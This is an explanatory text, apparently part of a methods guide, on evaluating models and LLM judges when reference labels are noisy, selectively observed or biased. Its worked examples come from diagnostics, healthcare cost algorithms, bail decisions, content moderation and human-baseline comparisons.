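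*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated what happens when the first assumption is false. In each dataset, 500 people took a laboratory culture test and four blood tests. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, while the culture test made separate errors. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value across 1,000 datasets.

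| Method of analysis | Culture test's specificity | Blood tests' recall | Blood tests' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the culture test as perfect | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Latent-class model with independent errors | 8% | 80% | 95% |
| Latent-class model with related errors among infected people | 97% | 96% | 98% |

The model that assumed independent errors underestimated the specificity of the culture test, the only test whose errors were independent. This is probably because, when an infected person had a positive culture and four negative blood tests, the agreement among the blood tests counted as strong evidence of no infection. In the same way, an AI model could be marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with four raters who all make the same mistake.

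Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for related errors even when researchers are unsure they exist, because doing so made estimates for the blood tests only slightly less precise in simulations. They also suggest comparing the predicted and observed frequency of each answer pattern. In real data on a bacterial disease, latent-class models that allowed too little dependence predicted too few patients with all-positive or all-negative results. Still, treating the culture test as perfect was worse overall than wrongly assuming independence.

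### Correcting language-model judges

When a language model judges another model's answers, developers often report the share of answers the judge accepts as the tested model's accuracy. The judge's verdicts are then the noisy labels. Because this score is a proportion, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct it if humans check some of the answers to estimate the judge's recall and specificity.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose this method and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-checked sample. In their example, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It therefore accepts 60% of the answers from a model that is right 50% of the time, and 84% from a model that is right 90% of the time. The raw score is too high for models below 75% accuracy and too low for models above it,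 so good and bad models look more alike than they are.

Correcting a judge's score can take more human labels than having humans grade a sample directly. For this judge, Lee and colleagues report that about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. But their example has a raw score of 0.3, which implies a true accuracy of zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. For a model with 50% accuracy, their variance formula implies about 640 human labels, split equally between right and wrong answers. Grading a random sample directly would take about 384.

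Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, made a similar comparison for eight language models judging one another. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the correction needed fewer human labels than direct grading for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model, even with the best split between right and wrong answers. On the image-based MMMU-Pro, it needed fewer for none. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but the correction would have needed four times as many human labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 gets about 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right about 80% of the time, but the correction depends on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones.

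The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by recall plus specificity minus one, which is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors, so if J is 0.1, a one-point error in the raw score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can reverse a comparison. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

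| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced more than twice the error of the raw comparison, yet the result still looked certain. Estimating the rates separately for each model avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. These checks can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. On mathematics questions they looked reasonable, yet the shared correction showed Qwen clearly ahead when the models were almost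 tied.

PPI++ in the table is a version of **prediction-powered inference**, which corrects the judge's average error without estimating its recall and specificity. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 10,000 answers. Humans check a random 200 of them and accept 98, while the judge accepts 122 of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is 12 points too high on the sample, so the corrected score is 60% minus 12 points, or 48%.

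Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. PPI++ also adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. If the judge is useless, that weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

PPI++ needs a separate human-checked sample for each new model. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one sample if the judge's error rates stay the same, but the biology example shows that reusing it can give badly wrong results. PPI++ seems the better default when humans can check a random sample of each model's answers, although its interval in that example also missed the true lead.

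These methods adjust the judge's score to match the human labels, which may also be wrong. Choi and colleagues extend the Rogan–Gladen approach to this case. Suppose people accept 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, they would accept 0.95 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 78% of its answers, so even a perfect correction to match their labels would give a score two percentage points too low.

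If a panel has established the true answers for some items, the evaluator can estimate the human error rates and use them to correct the judge's measured error rates. This correction requires the judge's and the humans' errors to be independent among items with the same true answer. Estimating the human error rates also adds uncertainty, and having people check more answers outside the panel's set doesn't remove it. If the human error rates are unknown, one human label per answer isn't enough to determine the model's accuracy.

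### Bounds without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, point out that language models share training data and methods, so the independence assumption behind Dawid–Skene is hard to defend when several of them are used as judges. They prove that without any assumption about how the errors are related, the models' answers alone are compatible with any share of truly positive items from 0% to 100%. Assuming that positive items get at least as many yes answers as negative ones doesn't narrow the range, because the answers might still contain no information about the truth.

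Outside evidence about accuracy does narrow it. If a judge catches at least a share a of true positives and correctly rejects at least a share b of true negatives, and it says yes to a share w of all items, the share of true positives lies between

(w + b − 1)/b and w/a,

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. This requires only minimum values for the judge's accuracy, and the same formula covers a combined vote by several models, however their errors are related.

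The formula also applies to human labels. If moderators label 8.75% of comments as violations, and an audit shows that they catch at least 80% of violations and correctly pass at least 95% of other comments, the real share is between 3.9% and 10.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 5%, but only if the rates are exactly 80% and 95%. With several judges, recording which judge gave each answer can narrow the range. In a test on toxic comments with three language models, using each model's own accuracy limits roughly halved the range compared with counting their votes.

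## When the human labels are biased

Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are violations, and 100 of the 1,000 are in a dialect the moderators don't speak. Every moderator flags all 200 violations, but also flags the same 50 harmless dialect comments, mistaking friendly insults for abuse. One model labels every comment correctly, and another copies the moderators' labels exactly.

| | Model that is always right | Model that copies the moderators |
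|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 200 | 250 |
| Accuracy against the labels | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| F1 against the labels | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy against the true answers | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| F1 against the true answers | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Scoring the models against these labels ranks them in the wrong order. Because the moderators agree on every comment, neither kappa nor a larger panel would reveal the error. An evaluator would conclude that the labels are perfect and that the better model made 50 mistakes.

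Giving a model more input data can make this problem worse, contrary to the widely shared view, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that extra information can only help a predictive algorithm. When the labels are biased, extra information may help the algorithm predict the labels without helping it find the true answers. For example, a model that can recognise the dialect can learn to repeat the moderators' mistake, which raises its measured score.

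Labels can be biased because the labelers share a misunderstanding. They can also be biased because they record something other than what the evaluator cares about, exist only for cases that somebody approved, or depend on the model's own output.

### Labels that measure something else

A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity used in place of one that nobody recorded. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studies a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. The algorithm is meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicts how much each patient's care will cost. That cost depends on how ill patients are, whether they seek care and what their doctors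 decide to do.

Obermeyer and colleagues took the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and compared them with the patients' costs and health.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median risk score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

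Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score from the algorithm. The algorithm still looks fair when judged by cost, because both groups went on to cost about the same. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates Black patients' needs. The algorithm doesn't use race as an input, so removing race can't fix the bias.

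The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new algorithms that differed only in the label, and looked at the top 3% of patients under each:

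| Label the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flare up | 12.1% | 26.7% |

An evaluator who scored both algorithms on cost would prefer the first. The Society of Actuaries also scored on cost when it compared ten of the most widely used algorithms.

Cost is an understandable choice because the programme exists partly to save money and insurers record costs carefully. The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. If Black patients have less access to care, missed diagnoses would hide some of their illness, and the real gap would be larger than the measured one. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, showed the same pattern.

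Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted illness within each score band. An evaluator who used the doctors' decisions as reference labels would therefore have kept most of the bias.

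### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

Scoring a model against what later happened avoids relying on raters' opinions, but people's decisions can determine which outcomes we observe. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) give the example of bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a model's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on all defendants.

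D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the same problem while advising a company that made small loans:

| | Loan officer approved | Loan officer refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model would approve | Repayment known | Repayment unknown |
| Model would refuse | Repayment known | Repayment unknown |

When the model rejected an applicant the loan officers had approved, the company could look up whether the borrower had repaid. It had no repayment record for applicants the officers had rejected but the model would have approved, so it was hard to tell whether the model could safely extend credit to more people.

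One response is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with similar records. But a loan officer may have noticed something at the interview that isn't in the record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results only on the assumption that no such hidden information affected which outcomes are missing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even without hidden information. This can happen when every loan officer refuses a certain type of applicant, because the data then contain no similar borrowers for comparison.

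**Contraction**, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases roughly at random, so that all its judges see similar defendants. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them fail to return. A stricter judge releases 800 of another 1,000, and 140 fail to return. The evaluator takes the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and counts the 100 with the highest predicted risk as jailed. If 60 of those 100 failed to return, the remaining 800 include 120 failures, 20 fewer than under the stricter judge. Every outcome in this calculation is known because the lenient judge released all 900.

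However, the comparison doesn't test the model alone, because the 100 people the lenient judge jailed stay in jail, including any the model would have released. Contraction also can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with bail judges, partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Such a simulation has to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violence or racial inequality, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including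 violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used near-random assignment in New York City to correct algorithms for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, which made the predictions more accurate and less discriminatory.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is a formula that uses age and criminal history to estimate a defendant's risk, and it leads to a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and decided another 943 without it.

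Randomisation makes it possible to compare the judge's errors in the two groups even though many outcomes are missing. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. The judge releases 560 people who behave well without the recommendation and 580 with it, and in each group also releases 140 who don't behave well. Nobody knows how many of the people who had to post bail would have behaved well if released. But random assignment makes the total number of defendants who would behave well if released about the same in both groups, so releasing 20 more of them means about 20 fewer cases of needless bail. The recommendation would therefore have prevented about 20 errors, assuming that it affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. In the real trial, the judge's error rate didn't change.

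The PSA did not decide alone in either group of the trial, so the data give only a range for how it compares with the judge. In the 943 cases without the recommendation, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and their outcomes are known. The judge imposed bail on 89 people whom the PSA would have released, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The PSA would have made more errors than the judge if at least 143 of the 195 behaved well, even if all 89 would have behaved well too. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining both groups, and D'Amour notes that this gives a narrower range than comparing an algorithm with the most lenient judge alone.

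The PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge for failures to appear in court and for new violent crime. It tended to recommend bail for people who didn't need it. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

These findings don't refute the bail simulation, which used a different algorithm. The Dane County error rates also count needless bail and missed misconduct as equally harmful, which another court might not accept. But the trial measured the effect on a real judge's decisions, and its result is typical so far. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research on courts, finds that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

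**Missing diagnoses.** Medical researchers call the same problem *verification bias* and have studied it since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which examines predicting heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Suppose 100 patients are having a heart attack, and the doctors and an ECG model recognise the same 70. The doctors send the other 30 home without a definitive test. The model's recall is 100% among patients with a confirmed diagnosis, but its real recall is 70%.

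Sometimes no later test can show whether the human judgment was right. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores models in the usual way when the outcome is certain, and otherwise uses experts' guesses about what would have happened if life support had continued. That is probably better than leaving those patients out, but it brings back any bias the experts share.

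### When raters see the model's output

People who see a recommendation before deciding may move towards it. The Dane County trial measured how much by randomly selecting the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In the table, the judge's decision is the reference label and cash bail is the positive class.

| | Judge had not seen the PSA | Judge had seen the PSA |
|---|---|---|
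| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA's accuracy against the judge | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA's F1 against the judge | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The PSA used the same formula in both groups, and the judge's error rate was no lower in the second group. The score was higher because seeing the PSA made the judge more likely to agree with it. A product could gain several points in the same way by showing its output to the people who label its test data.

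Evaluators can avoid this by collecting the reference labels from people who haven't seen the model's output. They should also keep the model out of any panel whose vote becomes the reference. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 medical articles, gives the same advice for references that combine several tests. Including the test being evaluated causes *incorporation bias*, because the test is then partly compared with itself.

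### Rechecking only the disagreements

A model can also influence the labels by determining which ones people recheck. Suppose a model and the labels are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, including 60 that both get wrong. They disagree on 80 items, and an expert who is always right relabels them.

| | Items | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and label both right | 860 | Match | Match |
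| Only the model wrong | 40 | No match | No match |
| Only the label wrong | 40 | No match | Match |
| Model and label both wrong | 60 | Match | Match |
| Model's measured accuracy | | 92% | 96% |

The model's true accuracy is 90%. Relabelling improved the labels, removing 40 errors and adding none, but it raised the score from two points too high to six. The expert's corrections could only raise the score, because each one turned a mismatch into a match. Correcting the 60 errors that the model and the labels share would have lowered the score, but nobody checked those items.

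After perfect relabelling of the disagreements,

measured accuracy = true accuracy + x,

where x is the share of items on which the model repeats a wrong label. With independent errors, only about 10 of the 1,000 items would be wrong in both, and the measured accuracy would be 91%. The method does the most damage when the model and the labels share a bias.

Medical researchers call this *discrepancy analysis*. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, similarly conclude that when the first test's result decides who gets a second test, estimates that ignore this selection are generally biased. The size of the bias depends partly on how common the disease is and how strongly the tests' errors are related.

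**Cleaning a benchmark.** The same shortcut can be used to correct a benchmark's answer key. If a strong model disagrees with the key on 80 of 1,000 questions, checking only those 80 takes much less work than checking all 1,000 and will probably turn up real mistakes. But the corrected key can still be biased towards the model that selected the questions.

Suppose the model in the table is Model A, and Model B is also right on 90% of items but repeats none of the wrong labels. Cleaning the labels raises A's score from 92% to 96% and B's from 80% to 84%. The labels are now more accurate, but A still leads by 12 points even though both models are right equally often.

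Using several models to choose which items to recheck helps if the models make different mistakes. In this example, rechecking every item on which either model disagrees with the label would correct all 100 label errors, because B is right on each of them. Rechecking this way misses only the label errors that every model repeats. *CARE* (2026) points out that hidden factors other than quality can affect several models' judgements at once, so language models may share many of these errors.

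A better audit also checks a random sample of the agreements. Of the 920 items on which Model A and the labels agree, 60 are wrong, so an expert who checks 200 of them should find about 13 errors. That rate implies about 60 shared errors across all 920 items (13/200 × 920), and subtracting those six percentage points from 96% gives the correct accuracy of 90%. The margin of error is about three points. A plain random sample of 280 items would have required the same number of expert checks and given an almost equally precise estimate, without singling out the disagreements.

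The expert should not know the original label, the model's answer, or which items are disagreements. An expert who knows that a strong model rejected a label may be quicker to reject it too. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues mention modified forms of discrepancy analysis that retest some agreements, but say more research is needed to show whether these remove enough of the bias. The calculation above works only because the expert is always right. If the expert also mistakes the dialect's friendly insults for abuse, the audit will confirm the biased labels.

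### Checking for errors that the raters share

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label bias "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", because a difference between groups could be real or could come from biased labels. Results by subgroup show the difficulty. In the dialect example, violations are equally common in both groups:

| | 100 dialect comments | 900 other comments |
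|---|---|---|
| Share that are violations | 20% | 20% |
| Share labelled as violations | 70% | 20% |
| F1 of the always-right model against the labels | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| F1 of the copying model against the labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The evaluator can't see the first row. Without it, the better model appears to fail badly on dialect comments, catching only 20 of 70 "violations", while the biased model appears to treat both groups equally well. Subgroup results are still worth calculating, because a 50-point gap in the labelling rate shows where to look, but they can't show whether the model or the labels are wrong.

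**Matched pairs** can show whether moderators are biased against a dialect. The evaluator rewrites each dialect comment in standard language without changing its meaning, then gives the two versions to different moderators so that nobody compares them. If moderators flag 70 of the 100 originals and 20 of the rewritten versions, the dialect itself accounts for the difference, provided the rewriting didn't make the insults milder. The evaluator can run the same pairs through a model to see whether it has learned the bias. Matched pairs show only that the decisions are inconsistent, so someone who understands the dialect still has to say which version the moderators judged correctly.

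**Later outcomes** provide evidence that doesn't depend on the original raters, as the laboratory results did for health costs. However, they have to cover both kinds of decision. Successful appeals can reveal posts that moderators wrongly removed, but not violations they left up, because nobody appeals those decisions.

Outcomes also depend on luck. A doctor who correctly estimates a 5% risk and sends the patient home has made a reasonable decision even if the patient later falls ill. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes this argument in a study of how language models make decisions. Experts could not provide a credible key of correct choices for the study's insurance-claims problems either, because the key would have depended on which experts supplied it. Averaging over many similar cases reduces the effect of luck but doesn't help if the original decision-maker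 had different information from the model.

### How much bias would change the conclusion

When none of these checks is possible, a *sensitivity analysis* can still show how much bias it would take to overturn a result. Under the rule from the previous section, one model's lead in accuracy over another is safe only if it exceeds twice the share of wrong labels. The copying model leads by five points, so the ranking would reverse if 26 labels (2.6% of the dataset) were wrong among the 50 comments on which the models differ.

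*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) applies a sensitivity analysis to expert judgements about 651 pairs, 222 of which the experts labelled "direct". The main result was a score of 0.658 on a form of AUC, where chance could explain scores up to 0.581. When labels were switched at random, the score fell to that level only after 20% of the labels in each class had changed, or 30% of the "not direct" labels. But random changes imitate noise, and bias can do more harm with fewer errors. The study also switched labels in the most damaging way, limited to 17 pairs whose labels a statistical model had flagged as plausibly wrong, and the score fell only to 0.641. This is good evidence that the result can survive isolated mistakes, but the 17 pairs might not include errors that all the experts shared.

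Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed a sensitivity analysis for bias that affects one group more than another. Tools that predict reoffending rely on records of arrests, and police don't catch everyone who commits a crime. Fogliato and colleagues ask what would happen if white offenders escaped arrest more often than Black offenders. Their method has three steps:

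1. Choose a number of "hidden reoffenders", white defendants who committed another crime without being arrested for it.
2. Change that many labels from "no" to "yes", placing them where they would raise the metric most and then where they would lower it most.
3. Increase the number until the conclusion changes.

They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial risk score long disputed over racial bias. Its defenders had argued that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to be rearrested. If 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, that equality might not hold for actual reoffending, and at 7% it would not hold however the hidden reoffenders were distributed across scores. In a second statistical test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to break the equality if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10.

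In data from Pennsylvania, a tool that Fogliato and colleagues built appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If the data missed about 1,000 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of all the white offenders who reoffended, that would fully explain the apparent bias. An agency that adjusted the tool to remove this bias could then make it underestimate white offenders' risk.

The analysis also tests the common explanation that the gaps in COMPAS's error rates only reflect the two groups' different rates of reoffending. Setting the share of hidden reoffenders to 12% makes the reoffending rates equal, but the gaps in error rates then grow for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders.

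The ranges can be too wide to be useful. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants when scored against arrests. With 5% hidden reoffenders, its AUC for actual reoffending could be from 0.63 to 0.76, and with 12%, from 0.51 to 0.84. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to selective labels, where the question is how strongly a selection policy would have to affect the data to change a verdict on fairness.

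Only outside evidence can show how much bias is plausible. For drug offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. A few per cent of hidden reoffenders therefore seems easily possible for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests, so conclusions based on those arrests are probably safer.

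## Comparing the model with human raters

An accuracy of 74% is poor if people score 95% on the same task, but good if they score 68%. Evaluators therefore often report a *human baseline*, the score that human raters get on the task. The baseline helps only if the people and the model take the same test, and it's easy to give one of them a harder test by accident.

### How the choice of reference favours one side

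Suppose each rater is right on 80% of yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent. By the formula given earlier, two raters then agree on 68% of items. An evaluator reports 68% as the human baseline, then scores the model against the majority vote of three raters. That vote is right on 89.6% of items. If the model is also right on 80% of items, with independent errors, it matches the vote on

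0.80 × 0.896 + 0.20 × 0.104 = 74%

of them. The model looks six points better than a human, although it is exactly as accurate as one. A larger panel makes the false lead bigger, up to 12 points, because its vote gets closer to the true answer and a single rater's label does not.

An evaluator makes the opposite mistake by scoring each rater against a majority vote that includes the rater's own label. A rater on a panel of three disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues disagree with the rater, which happens on 16% of items, so the rater scores 84%. A model would have to be right on 93% of items to match that score. A panel member who labeled items by coin flip would still score 66%.

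| Reference for the human rater | Human score | Score of an equally accurate model against a three-rater vote | Model's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 68% | 74% | +6 points |
| A three-rater vote that includes the rater | 84% | 74% | −10 points |
| A vote of three other raters | 74% | 74% | 0 |

The comparison in the last row needs a fourth rater. With only three, the evaluator can instead score both the model and the human raters against one rater at a time, and both get 68%.

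### Why a model of the average judge can beat every judge

A model can also actually be more accurate than the people whose judgements it was trained on. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted that psychologist's judgements from the scores. On average, the psychologists' judgements correlated 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions correlated 0.31. The formulas did better, even though they were not fitted to the diagnoses, because they weighted the scores the same way for every patient, while a person's weighting varies from case to case.

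Dawes (1971) found the same effect in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*. An admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the students' later ratings by faculty, and a formula that imitated the committee reached 0.25. (Only admitted students received later ratings, which probably lowers both figures.)

These gains are small compared with what was possible. Dawes's 1979 review of both studies gives correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 for formulas fitted to the outcomes themselves. Imitating the judges removed their inconsistency but kept their mistakes about which scores matter.

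The same can happen with yes-or-no labels. Suppose raters share a misunderstanding that leads them to the wrong answer on 100 of 1,000 items, and each rater also departs from the shared view at random on 15% of items.

| | True accuracy | Agreement with a randomly chosen rater |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 78% | 74.5% |
| Majority of five raters | 88% | 83% |
| Model that has learned the shared view | 90% | 85% |
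| Model that is always right | 100% | 78% |

A platform that replaced a single moderator with the model that reproduces the moderators' shared view would cut its error rate from 22% to 10%. Matching that would take more than five moderators per item. But people affected by the shared misunderstanding would be slightly worse off, because the model gets all 100 of those items wrong, while a single moderator gets about 15 of them right by accident. An evaluator who had only the human labels would prefer this model to the one that is always right.

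The gain also depends on the raters' departures from their usual judgments being mistakes. If a doctor departs from the usual view because of something the patient said, a model given only the test results will remove useful information along with the noise. Goldberg and Dawes could tell that their formulas were better because they could check them against outcomes.

### Designing a fair comparison

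1. Test the people and the model on the same items. If people answer only 100 items and get 90% right, the margin of error is about six points, and those 100 may be easier than the rest.
2. Use the same reference raters for both, and leave out the rater under test. With raters A, B, C and D, score A against the majority of B, C and D, and score the model against that same majority. Repeat this with each rater left out, then average the results.
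3. Give both sides the same information, instructions and time. This shows which of them judges the material better. To find out whether a hospital should adopt a model, it makes more sense to let the doctors work as they normally do, with patient histories and earlier scans.
4. Match the decision thresholds. A rater who answers only yes or no has a fixed threshold, but the evaluator can move the model's until it marks the same share of items positive as that rater.
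5. Compare the scores item by item with a paired test.

A model can score higher than a human rater simply because the two use different thresholds. In the earlier three-group example, flagging the top 100 comments gives an F1 of 0.40 and flagging the top 500 gives 0.46. If a model and a cautious moderator rank the comments identically, but the model flags the top 500 and the moderator only the top 100, the model's F1 is six points higher even though it is no better at distinguishing violations from other comments.

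A paired test is more sensitive because people and models tend to find the same items easy. Suppose both answer 400 items:

| | Rater matches the reference | Rater doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the reference | 320 | 32 |
| Model doesn't match | 16 | 32 |

The model scores 88% and the rater 84%. If these scores came from two unrelated sets of items, the 95% interval for the model's lead would run from −0.8 to 8.8 points, so chance could explain it. The paired calculation uses only the 48 items on which exactly one of them matched, and gives an interval from 0.6 to 7.4 points. Both intervals apply only to this rater. A claim about raters in general needs several raters and an interval that accounts for the choice of both raters and items.

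### Rater equivalence

A comparison with one rater doesn't settle whether the model could replace a panel. Resnick and colleagues propose reporting a model's *rater equivalence*, the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement scores at least as well as the model. The evaluator finds it as follows:

1. For each item, set aside one rater's label as the reference.
2. Combine the labels of k other raters into a single answer, and score it against the reference.
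3. Repeat with different choices of raters and average the scores, then do the same for other values of k. The resulting graph of score against panel size is the *power curve*.
4. Score the model against the same reference labels and find the panel size at which the power curve reaches its score.

If each rater is right 80% of the time, one rater scores 68% against another's labels, a majority of three scores 74%, and a majority of five scores 77%. Two raters score no better than one if a coin toss breaks their ties. A model that is right on 87% of items scores 72%, the same as a panel with three raters on 73% of the items and two on the rest, so its rater equivalence is about 2.7.

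The method reserves separate raters for the reference, so no panel gets credit for agreeing with itself. Its results depend on combining the panel's labels well. If the evaluator took one panel member's answer at random, every panel would score 68%, and the same model would appear equivalent to an infinite number of raters. Resnick and colleagues therefore combine the labels in a way that estimates the probability that the next rater will say yes. They prove that this is the best possible method under cross-entropy, a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident wrong probabilities.

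Estimates of how many human raters a model is worth assume that raters are interchangeable and judge independently. The simplest version also assumes that the panel and the reference raters come from the same population. With five labels per item, a panel can have at most four raters, so a model that outperforms a panel of four can only be reported as worth "at least four" raters. The estimate also tends to be too high when there are few items.

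Rater equivalence suits labels that are opinions, but it can be badly misleading if the raters share an error. In the dialect example, the moderators agree with one another on every comment and with the model on only 95%, so the model scores below a single moderator even though it is always right.

### The alternative annotator test

Researchers often want a yes-or-no answer about whether a language model can take over a labelling job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that needs at least three human annotators and, in their estimate, 50 to 100 items:

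1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, count how many of the remaining annotators match the model and how many match the person left out.
2. Work out the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Run a paired test of whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the higher cost of human work, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
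4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, since it scores the model and the person left out on the same items and against the same remaining annotators. But its margin can be wide enough for a model that guesses at random to pass. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no items. When one is left out, an item can separate that person from the model only if the other two agree. The person matches an agreeing pair on 52% of all items, and the random model does so on 34%. The 18-point gap is within the 20-point margin for experts, so the random model would pass with several thousand items.

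On 100 items the coin would usually fail, because 100 items are too few to establish such a narrow result. Calderon and colleagues also warn that researchers could choose weak annotators to make a model look good, and they recommend a margin below 0.1 and more items when annotators agree poorly. With a margin of 0.1, a model in this example would have to be right on more than 63% of items.

They prove that the ideal judge under this test predicts the majority vote on every item, or the average when ratings are numerical. The test therefore rewards what the formulas of Goldberg and Dawes did, and a model can get the best possible result while repeating every error the annotators share.

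Whether a model passes also depends on the details of the task. When labelling skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features, such as whether a border was irregular.

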